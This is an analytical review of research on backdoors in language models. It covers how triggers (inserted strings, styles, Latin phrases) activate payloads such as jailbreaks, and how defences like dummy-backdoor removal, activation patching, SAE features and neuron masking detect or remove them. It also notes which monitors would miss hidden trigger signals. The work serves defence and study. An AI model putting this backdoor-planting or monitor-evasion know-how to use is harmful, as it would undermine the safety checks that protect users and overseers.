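Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two shifts. If one trigger shifts the average activation by (3, 4, 0) and another by (6, 8, 0), the similarity is 1, although the second shift is twice as large. Shifts of (3, 4, 0) and (4, 0, 3) have a similarity of 12/25, or 0.48.

Mahmoud and colleagues compare different models on the same prompt, while Iwahana and colleagues compare prompts with and without the trigger in a single model. The TAC therefore leaves out features that training made more active on every prompt, such as the weight-modified feature in the previous section. But it includes any effect the trigger would have in a model without the backdoor. If the trigger is Shakespearean English, for example, part of the TAC represents archaic prose.

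Iwahana and colleagues trained models on pairs of backdoors and compared the two TACs layer by layer. All the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests, but they used three types of trigger: an inserted string ("BadMagic" or a long run of random letters), a style (biblical or Shakespearean), or a sentence structure (such as a question that opens with a word like "how"). From the middle layers onward, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. It varied more in the early layers, where one would expect the activations to reflect the wording of the prompt.

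Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.6 is high. However, Iwahana and colleagues did not measure the similarity between triggers with different payloads, so we can't conclude from their results that the payload is what matters. Each model also learned both of its backdoors in the same training run. Training a single LoRA adapter to connect two triggers to one payload likely encourages a shared internal pathway. Backdoors trained separately by two attackers might not overlap in the same way.

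### Do similar answers explain the similarity?

Two jailbreak backdoors usually lead to similar answers, because both make the model comply with the same request. The activations just before the answer could be similar for that reason alone. Iwahana and colleagues tested this possibility in two ways on Llama 3.1 8B, using the two inserted strings as triggers.

They first looked for prompts on which the two triggers produced clearly different answers, and found only 4 out of 99. On one of them, the model described a script in prose with one trigger and wrote code with the other. The TACs remained similar in the middle and later layers. This is weak evidence, because there were only four prompts and both answers still complied with the request.

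The other, more informative check compares the two planted triggers with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a jailbreak method that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a prompt. Iwahana and colleagues found 16 prompts on which the GCG string and both triggers led to answers with nearly the same meaning. On these prompts, the activation changes caused by the two triggers were still closer in direction to each other than either was to the change caused by the GCG string. Similar answers therefore cannot account for all of the similarity between the triggers. The rest could come from a mechanism specific to backdoors, or from training the model on both triggers together but not on the GCG string.

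### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

If two backdoors depend on the same internals, a defender could damage an unknown one by removing a known one. Iwahana and colleagues built a defence on this idea. The defender first creates a dummy backdoor by choosing a trigger, such as "BadMagic", and fine-tuning the suspect model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain it. The training data also include harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, to preserve the model's safety training. The defender then removes the dummy backdoor by fine-tuning the model to refuse 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic". The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger, and both steps together take under nine minutes on one graphics card.

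The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the unknown backdoor on Llama 3.1. For comparison, the middle column gives the rate when the model was trained only to refuse harmful requests without any trigger.

| Unknown trigger | Model as received | After plain refusal training | After planting and removing the dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
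| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

On Qwen2.5 and Mistral models of about the same size, the ASR fell to 3% or less in all six cases. In another experiment, removing one dummy also disabled three unknown backdoors that the model had learned together, reducing the ASR of each to about 4% or lower. The models mostly kept their scores on a general conversation benchmark, but the Mistral models' scores dropped from about 4.6 to about 4.1 out of 10 when the defender planted the dummy in a finished model.

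It is less clear what these results imply about mechanisms. Iwahana and colleagues do not report a control in which the defender trains the model to refuse "BadMagic" requests without first planting the dummy. The control matters because the triggers already overlapped. Before any training on "BadMagic", the Llama model with the random-letters backdoor complied with 33% of harmful requests containing that word, compared with 5% of requests without a trigger. Its backdoor evidently responded to odd strings in general, at least some of the time. Teaching the model to refuse despite one odd string might therefore weaken the backdoor even without the dummy.

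ASR is harder to interpret for the style triggers because an attack counts as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase from a fixed list. When Iwahana and colleagues used biblical style as the dummy trigger, the same kind of Llama model failed to refuse 86% of requests rewritten in that style even before they planted the dummy. Biblical style may work as an ordinary jailbreak on this model, or the rewriting may have garbled the requests so badly that little was left to refuse. Either way, a high ASR for a style trigger is not entirely due to a backdoor, so the inserted strings give cleaner evidence.

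### When the payloads differ

The defence also worked for two other payloads, as long as the dummy backdoor had the same payload as the unknown one. In one test, the trigger made a Mistral model begin its answers with "You are stupid". Planting and removing a dummy with that payload cut the unknown backdoor's ASR from 96–100% to 3% or less, whichever type of trigger the attacker had used. In the other test, the trigger made models answer maths problems wrongly. The defence raised Llama's accuracy on problems with the unknown trigger from 2% to 70.5%, close to its 72% on problems without a trigger.

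Iwahana and colleagues then gave the dummy the insult payload and kept the jailbreak payload for the unknown backdoor. The next table compares the unknown backdoor's ASR in this experiment with its ASR in the main one. Both experiments used the same triggers, "BadMagic" for the dummy and the random letters for the unknown backdoor, and the models learned both backdoors together.

| Model | Same payload, before | Same payload, after | Different payload, before | Different payload, after |
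|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 1.0% | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.8% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 48.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 1.0% | 82.8% | 83.8% |

The dummy's own ASR fell to 2% or less in every case. Iwahana and colleagues conclude that the shared mechanisms depend on the task and are not common to all backdoors. If so, a defender would have to know or guess what the attacker wants the model to do. The researchers suggest planting several dummies with different payloads and removing them together, but did not test this.

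This is the best direct evidence for the payload-dependent view, but changing the dummy's payload also changed the removal training. With a jailbreak dummy, the model was trained to refuse harmful requests that contained a strange string, which is almost exactly what the ASR measures. With an insult dummy, it was trained to give normal answers to harmless requests. Training on refusals would probably help more against a jailbreak backdoor even if the two pairs of backdoors overlapped equally inside the network. Qwen's drop of 34 points also shows that the effect across payloads is not always negligible. Iwahana and colleagues ran the test in only one direction, once per model, so it is unknown whether removing a jailbreak dummy would disable an insult backdoor.

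### Eight backdoors in one model

Iwahana and colleagues mostly kept the payload fixed and varied the trigger. Bouger and colleagues did the opposite. Each of their triggers consists of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", and the payloads fall into four classes:

| Class | Payloads |
|---|---|
| Language | The text continues in French, or in German |
| Sentiment | The text turns positive, or negative |
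| Fixed sentence | The model writes "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | The text continues in capitals, or in lowercase |

Bouger and colleagues put all eight backdoors together in each model by continuing its pretraining on ordinary web text, with 1% of the examples poisoned for each backdoor. They used two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, a French–English family. Gaperon's developers had deliberately built in two backdoors during pretraining, one with a French trigger and one with a German trigger. Bouger and colleagues kept those two and added the other six.

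To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on more web text in which 1% of the passages contained its three-word trigger, followed by the passage's original continuation. This taught the model to ignore the trigger. The training took 20 steps of 1,024 passages, so about 200 examples with the trigger were enough. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors intact, which rules out the model simply forgetting them while training on ordinary text.

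On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also removed the French one. Removing either letter-case backdoor removed the French one too, and removing the French one removed both of them. Removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the least affected by removing others. Their ASR stayed near 100% on average after Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors from the other classes, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. The Bob and Alice backdoors also affected each other unequally.

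These results fit the payload-dependent view only if "the same payload" is interpreted loosely. The backdoors that produce French text and lowercase English failed together even though their outputs differ, while those that produce two nearly identical sentences did not. Perhaps the model handles the language and letter-case backdoors in similar ways because they all change the form of the text but not its subject. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour does. A single short sentence could also be the easiest payload to learn, so the model may have learned it more firmly.

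On the larger Gaperon model, removing either the French or the German backdoor again removed the other. Removing either one also weakened the lowercase backdoor, which the model had acquired much later, and removing the lowercase backdoor weakened both language backdoors. An attacker's and a defender's backdoors can therefore overlap in this way even when they are planted in different phases of training.

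How much removing one backdoor weakens others also depends on the settings. In tests on Llama, the other backdoors weakened more when a larger share of the passages contained the trigger or when the learning rate was higher. The amount of transfer at one setting is therefore not a fixed measure of how much two backdoors have in common.

### Measuring whether two removals resemble each other

To explain why some removals spread, Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD), which compares how much two removals change each part of the network. For the French trigger, for example, they run the model on prompts with this trigger before and after a removal, and measure how far the activation at the last token moves in every attention head and MLP. This gives a list of distances, one for each component. The CASD of any other removal is the sum of the absolute differences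 between its list and the list for the removal of the French backdoor itself.

A made-up network with three components shows the calculation. All the shifts are averages over prompts with the French trigger.

| Component | French removed | Lowercase removed | Bob removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attention head 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| MLP | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The CASD is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 for the lowercase removal and 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = 0.9 for the Bob removal. Before any training, all shifts are zero and the CASD is 1.1, so a removal that doesn't affect the components the French backdoor relies on stays near that value. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where the sum runs over about a thousand components, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor ended with a CASD below 300. As the CASD shrank, the ASR stayed high until the CASD fell below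 a critical point, then dropped sharply.

Bouger and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the surviving ASR always rises with the CASD. They report mean correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 on the four Qwen and Llama models, and 0.72 on the larger Gaperon model. Three of the four means are identical to the correlation they report for all backdoors pooled. Averaging each backdoor's correlation gives lower values on the small models, about 0.66 for Llama 1B and 0.73 for Qwen3-1.7B, although these averages include letter-case backdoors that the models had learned only weakly. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation is above 0.8 for every backdoor.

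CASD describes well which removals worked, but even a high correlation doesn't explain why removing the German or lowercase backdoor also suppresses the French one, while removing Bob does not. The reference is a model that ignores the French trigger. Any other removal that suppresses the French backdoor also produces a model that ignores this trigger, so its activations at the end of the trigger should have moved by similar amounts. A low CASD may therefore be a result of losing the backdoor, not the cause. The measure also ignores direction, so two removals could push the same component the same distance in opposite directions and still have a CASD of zero.

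### Three rare words

All eight triggers have the same form, which suggests a simpler explanation for the transfer. A model trained to ignore "Duende Lagom Boketto" may have learned to ignore any three rare words in the middle of an English text. The other backdoors would fail because the model no longer responded to their triggers, regardless of any similarity between their payloads. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that this could account for part of the transfer.

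What the backdoors do can't explain all of the sharing. The training data for removing the German backdoor and for removing the Bob backdoor differed only in which three rare words they contained. Training on either dataset should have taught the model to ignore the pattern equally well, but the French backdoor disappeared after training on one and survived training on the other. The difference must come from something the model had already associated with those words.

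Bouger and colleagues also replaced the trigger of the positive-sentiment backdoor with ten owl emojis. Removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, even though the removal data contained no rare words. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor. The researchers attribute this to the choice of pair, since other backdoors, such as the letter-case ones, interact more strongly with the French one. This is plausible, but one pair of backdoors is not enough to show how much of the transfer depends on the form of the trigger.

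Iwahana and colleagues varied the form of the trigger. Removing a backdoor triggered by an inserted word also removed backdoors triggered by style or sentence structure if they had the same payload. When the payloads differed, removal mostly failed to spread, even though both triggers were inserted strings. A similar trigger is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a removal to spread. In their cross-payload test, however, the removal data trained the model toward different behaviors, which weakens the result. The comparison between German and Bob avoids this problem because its data always trained the model to continue the text normally.

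### Backdoors that come to share a payload

An earlier defence appears to show that backdoors converge even when their payloads differ. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) took a model with a hidden backdoor that made it begin its answers with "Aha", and planted two more backdoors that both made it reply "What can I say". In a two-dimensional map of the last layer's activations, prompts with the hidden trigger then lay close to prompts with the two new ones. When they trained the model to answer normally despite the new triggers, the hidden backdoor disappeared as well. Averaged over three types of trigger, the attack success rate fell from 95–99% to 3–6% on three models. It was still 23% after the defence when the trigger was a sentence structure.

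However, the payloads no longer differed when the activations converged, because the hidden trigger also produced "What can I say" once the new backdoors were in place. Lin and colleagues attribute the convergence to this change, which they call answer overwriting. They also strengthened the convergence by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the activations of the two new triggers together. In the middle layers, before the answer was determined, the activations for the triggers followed different, complicated paths.

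Lin and colleagues showed this change in a model with a jailbreak backdoor. They disrupted the attention heads one at a time, layer by layer, and recorded how much the ASR of the original trigger fell. Before they planted the new backdoors, disrupting a head in layer 5 reduced the ASR by 97% on average, and disrupting one in layer 7 reduced it by only 19%. Afterwards, the reductions were 22% for layer 5 and 96% for layer 7. The old backdoor had moved to a new route, so the defence had created the overlap. This gives limited support to the payload-dependent view, since the backdoors came to overlap as they began to do the same thing. It is also a reason for caution about the high TAC similarities reported by Iwahana and colleagues, because they measured them in models that had learned both backdoors at once.

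### One switch or several

All of this work agrees with Mahmoud and colleagues that backdoors are not isolated from each other, and that a defender can use a known backdoor against an unknown one. The transfer between language and letter case even occurs across different payloads, as the single-switch view would predict. The findings differ on backdoors with fixed replies. Mahmoud and colleagues found that removing the shared directions during training prevented one such backdoor, Watching, from forming. Bouger and colleagues found that backdoors of this kind mostly survive the removal of all others.

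The two findings are compatible, because unlearning a trigger and removing a feature are different operations. If several triggers activate the same feature, a model can learn to ignore one trigger by cutting its link to the feature, which leaves the feature in place and the other triggers working. Failed transfer is therefore weak evidence against a shared feature. Successful transfer is better evidence that the triggers share something, but that could be how the model recognises a trigger.

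The models also differ in how many backdoors they contain. Mahmoud and colleagues planted one in each model, so an on/off switch would be enough to select between normal behaviour and the payload. A model with eight backdoors also has to select between payloads such as French and "MY NAME IS BOB", which a single switch can't do. At least some of the mechanism must be specific to each payload or group of payloads, and training on all eight backdoors together may have led the model to separate them.

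*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* offers some evidence against this view, because the "backdoor signature" it identifies recurs across different payloads. For each poisoned copy of the model, the defender trains another on the same clean data without the poison and subtracts its weights, so the effects of ordinary fine-tuning largely cancel. The defender then scores each channel (a group of related weights) in the MLP layers by how much the poison changed it and how closely these changes align across copies. Suppressing the highest-scoring channels and briefly retraining the model cut the attack success rate of a refusal backdoor from 100% to 10.7%.

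But the alignment across copies contributed almost nothing to the defence's success. The attack success rate was 10.3% when the defence chose channels only by the size of the change, but still 77.0% when it chose them only by alignment. The payloads shown as examples for the copies are also all one-line insults, so they are less varied than the description implies. The result suggests that backdoors with different payloads tend to alter the same places in the network. It gives much less support to the claim that they alter those places in the same direction, which a common switch would require.

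## The view that triggers use machinery the model already has

Bouger and colleagues found that French and German backdoors tend to disappear together, while a backdoor that writes "MY NAME IS BOB" mostly survives the removal of others. One possible explanation is that the language backdoors rely on components that a multilingual model already uses to determine which language it writes in. A trigger for French would then only have to activate those components. On this view, two backdoors overlap to the extent that their payloads use the same ability.

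Researchers can test this view by checking whether a trigger works through components that the model also uses on ordinary prompts. If it does, a detector that looks for activity the model doesn't normally show may miss the backdoor, and removing the components it uses may damage ordinary abilities that depend on them.

### Two harmless triggers

Most of the evidence comes from Gaperon, the French–English model family with two backdoors inserted during pretraining. The French trigger is "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and the German one is "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". *Gaperon* (2025), the paper that introduced the models, reports 25,600 poisoned samples for each language. In a typical sample, an English sentence breaks off at the trigger and continues in translation. One German sample lists a heroine's helpers, "including a pyro-nervous", and continues after the trigger with a "Hexe" (witch)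 and an "androgyner Totenbeschwörer" (androgynous necromancer). When given the triggers, the largest model, with 24 billion parameters, switches to French 99.3% of the time and to German 99.0%.

These models suit the question well because software can identify the language of a text, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. The triggers were also part of pretraining, so a separate round of fine-tuning can't explain what the two backdoors have in common.

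### Heads for triggers and heads for languages

The attention part of each layer has several heads that work in parallel. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that matter most to the triggers and compared them with those that matter most to the output language.

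They used activation patching, which copies part of the model's activity from one run into another. To find the trigger heads, they ran the model on English text followed by a fake trigger, three Latin words of the same length as the real ones. They then replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger and measured how much more probable the first word of the French continuation became. To find the language heads, they used English text in one run and French text in the other, without triggers. They repeated both tests for German and kept the ten heads with the largest effects in each test.

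To compare two sets of heads, they used the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two sets of ten that share x heads have an index of

J = x / (20 − x)

In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German. The ten trigger heads and ten language heads shared five heads for French and six for German. Two random sets of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average. Across the three model sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads.

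Much the same heads stood out for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the language heads are not a by-product of the backdoors. The most strongly shared head also produced similar average output after the trigger and after ordinary text in the corresponding language. The cosine similarity between the two averages was 0.37 to 0.80 in five of the six combinations of model size and language, but only 0.13 for French in the smallest model.

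However, the test is biased towards finding an overlap. The model writes French in both conditions, so it has to use whatever produces French words, however it chose the language. The heads that stand out most clearly in both French tests are in layers 27 and 30, near the end of the network. This shows that the trigger and ordinary French use some of the same late heads, but not that they share machinery throughout the network.

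Lasnier and colleagues also removed the shared heads and measured how well the models predicted the right continuation. For German, prediction got worse both with the trigger and with ordinary German text, as the view predicts. For French, it barely changed in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that the models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to process it. This is plausible, but it leaves German as the main evidence that the shared heads are necessary.

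### The path of the French trigger

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model layer by layer. They measured the model's preference for French as the average score of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. They then broke the trigger by replacing its input vectors with noise and restored one component at a time to its value from the intact run. A component's contribution is

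recovery = (patched − broken) / (intact − broken)

The typical preference was +5.5 with the trigger intact and −0.9 with it broken. If restoring a component raises the preference to +3.1, its recovery is 4.0 of the 6.4 lost, or about 63%.

The path has three stages. In the first, in layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last one. No head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten account for 20 to 25%. The tokens within each word must be in the right order, but the order of the words matters much less. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six word orders, and 70% of the time in the sixth, where the words were completely reversed.

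The signal then passes through the middle of the network in a form that ordinary language probes don't detect. These probes are simple classifiers that use the model's activations to identify text as French or English. They recognised ordinary French at every layer, but on triggered prompts they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, particularly layers 17 to 26. The signal must still have been present there, because replacing the last token's activation at any layer with its value from the broken run removed the preference for French.

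The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into a preference for French words, which accounts for about 63% of the effect. The probes classify the activations as French again at this point. The attention module in layer 17 contributes another 22%, but its effect varies so much between prompts that its role is unclear.

Kulumba and colleagues go somewhat beyond their evidence when they describe the hidden signal as perpendicular to the model's natural direction for French. They estimated that direction from 30 pairs of English and French sentences, and after the first few layers, different pairs gave different directions. As they acknowledge, there is no stable French direction for the signal to be perpendicular to in the layers where the probes fail. They do establish that a defender who watches the middle layers for signs of French would miss the trigger.

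The results support a weaker version of the claim that triggers use existing machinery. The model had to learn to recognise three Latin words and carry the result forward, and it seems to use a separate internal code for this. It may reuse only the final step, which turns the decision to write French into French words. The two studies also disagree about layers 27 and 30, where Lasnier and colleagues found their most clearly shared heads but Kulumba and colleagues found no large effect of attention.

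The whole signal passes through the last token, which is partly unavoidable because the model predicts the next word from that position. Corrupting the position could block the signal, but it can also produce nonsense, because the position carries everything else the model needs for its prediction. A defender would need to remove only part of what it carries.

### Small sets of heads and neurons

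The Gaperon triggers are unusual because they come from pretraining and have a harmless effect. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied more typical backdoors, which they planted by fine-tuning two chat models. They ranked attention heads by a similar kind of patching, inserting each head's average output on triggered prompts into a run on a clean prompt and measuring how much more likely the payload became. They then set the 32 highest-ranked heads, about 3% of the total, to zero on triggered prompts.

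| Model | Payload | ASR before | ASR without the 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Wrong news category | 100.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Fixed refusal | 100.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Jailbreak | 75.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Wrong news category | 91.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed refusal | 100.0% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Jailbreak | 78.9% | 54.3% |

Yu and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of over 90% from removing about 3% of attention heads, and repeat the figure in a retitled version, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. The figure holds for only two of the six backdoors, both in Llama. In Qwen, removing heads barely weakened the fixed refusal.

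Summing the average outputs of the 32 heads into a "backdoor vector" gave better control. Adding this vector to the last token at a single layer raised the ASR of Llama's jailbreak backdoor on clean prompts from zero to 85%. Subtracting it on triggered prompts cut the ASR to 0.4%. Vectors built from random heads had little effect. The jailbreak results were weaker on Qwen, where the ASR was 27% after adding the vector and 56% after subtracting it.

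Even the modest results for the fixed refusal overstate the effect. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post by an independent researcher on the forum LessWrong, repeated that experiment on fresh prompts. The original measure counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the exact sentence it had learned, so "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" counted as a failed attack. Counting every kind of refusal reduced the measured success of removing heads from Llama from about 30% to 1%. Removing heads also made both models worse on prompts without the trigger. The backdoor vector did better, but restored only 46% of the good answers expected from Llama and 28% of those expected from Qwen.

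None of this shows whether the heads had a related function before the backdoor was added, because Yu and colleagues ranked them only in models that already had a backdoor. A small set of heads could be existing machinery that the trigger activates, or heads that fine-tuning dedicated to the backdoor.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeSeek* that backdoors rely on dedicated parts of the model. They trained a mask that switches individual neurons on or off, rather than ranking components one by one, and counted each output of the attention and MLP matrices as a neuron. The training rewarded masks that removed few neurons, kept the model's normal answers and stopped the payload. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off 0.42% of neurons cut the ASR of a refusal backdoor from 100% to zero, and to 0.4% on questions from another dataset. Switching off 0.13% cut the ASR of a jailbreak backdoor from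 91% to 6%. The models' scores in maths, general knowledge and common sense mostly fell by less than four points.

The researchers conclude that backdoors rely on specialised circuits separate from the model's normal abilities. If so, triggers do not depend on existing machinery in the way the Gaperon studies suggest. But the removed neurons could simply connect the trigger to that machinery. That would also explain why removing them stopped the backdoor and left normal abilities intact.

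Another result in *SafeSeek* supports this reading. The researchers looked for a set of neurons that could run the refusal backdoor with all others turned off. In Llama, this set contained about 1.7% of neurons, four times as many as they had to remove to stop the backdoor. They report that the overlap between this set and the cleaned model is also 1.70% of all neurons, so almost every neuron in the set was still present after the backdoor stopped working. The researchers take the small overlap as evidence of separation, but it is small only because the set itself is small.

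The tests of maths and general knowledge also don't measure whether the model can still refuse requests normally, which is the most important ability to check here. A refusal backdoor might use the model's ordinary means of refusing, so removing the backdoor could damage them.

### Features that detect and features that control

Antoun and colleagues looked for pieces smaller than a whole activation vector by training SAEs on the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models. They placed them on the output of the attention modules, on the output of the MLPs and on the residual stream. A feature that fires after the French trigger could represent the trigger, the French language or the act of translating, so they compared three kinds of text:

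- 5,000 English prompts that end with the trigger
- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate a text into the target language
- 100,000 samples of the models' pretraining mixture, about 100 million tokens, without any that contain a trigger

A good trigger feature should fire on the last token of the trigger and nowhere in the other two sets. Its recall is the share of triggered prompts on which it fires, and its precision is the share of its firings that are on triggered prompts. The F1 score combines the two:

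F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One feature, for example, fired on every French-triggered prompt (recall of 1), but more than half of its firings were on other text (precision of 0.487), so its F1 score was 0.655. The best features have F1 scores very close to 1.

Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if its F1 is high. They call it a causal handle only if either ablating it stops the triggered language switch or steering with it produces the target language without the trigger. They tested up to ten candidates from each SAE on 100 prompts and used software to identify the language of the text that followed.

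The clearest results come from layer 15 of the larger model. The researchers trained these SAEs on data enriched with triggered examples, which made up about 1% of it. The table gives the best result from four SAEs for each part of the network, so the figures in a row can come from different SAEs. The last column gives the percentage-point drop in how often triggered prompts produce the target language.

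| Target | SAE trained on | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 |

Every part of the network contains a nearly perfect detector, but only the residual stream gives real control. The path that Kulumba and colleagues traced explains much of this difference, because the trigger's signal is already in the stream by layer 15. Ablating a feature of the attention output changes only what that layer adds and leaves the signal from earlier layers intact. An SAE on the residual stream reconstructs everything that has accumulated so far, so ablating a feature there can remove the signal.

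The failure of steering is harder to interpret because Antoun and colleagues scaled each push by the feature's largest activation on prompts without a trigger. A feature that detects the trigger well rarely activates on these prompts, so the push may have been close to zero for the features with the best F1. The ablation results do not have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

A feature near the output can also seem more influential than it is. In the last layer, the best French feature fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on them. It promoted common French words such as articles and prepositions. A standard estimate of influence, which multiplies a feature's activation by the output's sensitivity to it, ranked this feature among the top 20 on 92% of prompts. Yet steering with the layer's candidates produced French at most 3% of the time, and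 ablating all of them left the trigger working. The features apparently reflect a switch to French that has already been determined earlier in the model's computation.

### When the reconstruction breaks the backdoor

The four residual-stream SAEs used for the French results show why an ablation counts only if the backdoor still works at least half the time with the SAE reconstruction alone.

| Dictionary size | Target for active features per token | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Triggered French, reconstruction only | Triggered French, features ablated |
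|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 1% | 0% | not valid |
| 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 | 4% | 89% | 28% |
| 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 1% | 0% | not valid |

With two of the SAEs, the trigger stopped working as soon as the reconstruction was in place, before the researchers had ablated anything. The reconstruction had lost whatever the later layers needed, so if the researchers had then ablated a feature and compared the result with the untouched model, the feature would have appeared to control the backdoor completely. For valid ablations, they measure the drop from the trigger's success rate with the full reconstruction in place. The two SAEs failed even though they had more active features than the others, which should have made their reconstructions more accurate.

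The main result also depends heavily on the choice of SAE. Of the four in the table, only one could both induce and suppress the French backdoor. Another suppressed it fairly well but could not induce it. All four had a nearly perfect detector, so an auditor who chose an SAE by F1 score could not have told which one worked.

In the successful case, the model went back to writing English after the ablation instead of breaking down. It did so on 89% of triggered prompts, and on 97% for German. The Matryoshka SAE, a different design that learns several nested dictionaries at once, also reached an F1 of 1 on French at this layer, but its features steered only 2% of clean prompts into French.

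### Why German is easy to stop and hard to start

Ablating features of the best residual SAEs at layer 15 reduced triggered German from 92% to zero, but steering with them never produced German on a clean prompt. Across SAEs for every layer of the larger model, steering reached 54% for French and only 1% for German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German makes up less than 1% of the training mixture. On their account, one direction is enough to disrupt an existing switch to German but not to create one from an English prompt.

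Their own results cast doubt on this explanation. When they trained SAEs on data without triggers, one residual feature at the same layer steered 93% of clean prompts into German. A single direction can thus push the model into German, so the amount of German in its training can't fully explain the earlier failures. The SAEs trained on the enriched data may have learned a feature for the trigger at the expense of one for German.

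This possibility also fits the results from the SAE that did best on French, where feature 11807 is the best detector of both triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each. That SAE was trained with a target of one active feature per token, which strongly favors merging two similar signals into one feature. Ablating the SAE's candidate features stops both backdoors, but steering with them produces only French.

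Antoun and colleagues measured this kind of sharing across layers. They counted a feature as shared if its F1 was at least 0.8 for both triggers in the same SAE. The small model had no shared features in any of the 10 layers where a comparison was possible. The larger model had some in 13 of 27 layers, with an average Jaccard index of 0.37. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar trend in attention heads. The ten main heads for the French trigger and the ten for the German trigger had three heads in common in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest.

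Larger models may thus handle the two triggers in a more unified way, but the shared features don't show what the common processing is. Both triggers consist of three grand-sounding Latin words, and none of the three sets of text that Antoun and colleagues compared was designed to include similar phrases that aren't triggers. A feature that fires on any such phrase could therefore score highly for both. Lasnier and colleagues controlled for this with their fake triggers, so the overlap between heads is better evidence. But both backdoors change the language of the text, so that overlap could come from either shared language machinery or a general backdoor switch.

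### Searching without the trigger

An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually does not know the trigger. Antoun and colleagues approximated this situation with SAEs trained on trigger-free data. At layer 15 of the larger model, the best detectors in these SAEs still reached F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Steering with residual features produced French output for 91% of clean prompts and German output for 93%.

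These features support the view that the model has language controls separate from the trigger, but the researchers could not show that the triggers work through them. In the SAEs whose features steered most strongly, reconstruction alone reduced triggered French to 16% and triggered German to zero, so the ablation tests were invalid. At layer 26, the reconstructions preserved the backdoors, and ablating features cut French from 75% to 39% and German from 92% to 39%. However, the features at that layer were poor detectors, with an F1 of at most 0.17 for French.

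The experiment is also easier than a real audit. The SAEs were not trained on the triggers, but the researchers used triggered prompts to choose which features to test. An auditor would have to search tens of thousands of features without such prompts. Steering with every feature and looking for unusual behaviour would not reveal Gaperon's backdoor. It would turn up features for writing French, which any French–English model should have, and nothing about them would indicate that someone had connected them to three Latin words.

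### From a change of language to a harmful answer

Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to have the same division of roles, with some features detecting the trigger, others carrying its effect forward and others reflecting the output. They do not expect the same layers or features to matter. This is reasonable, since any backdoor has to connect an input to an output. The claim that the output end uses machinery the model already has is harder to extend to other backdoors, because it depends on the payload.

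A trigger that switches the output to French is close to the ideal case for reuse, because a multilingual model already has to choose a language for every text it writes. Chat models also have much of the knowledge needed for harmful answers, but safety training has taught them to refuse. A jailbreak trigger may therefore work mainly by suppressing refusal rather than by calling up an ability. *SafeSeek* identified a set of components, about 3% of heads and 0.8% of neurons, whose removal raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. A possible test is whether jailbreak triggers suppress these same components, as they should if they use existing machinery.

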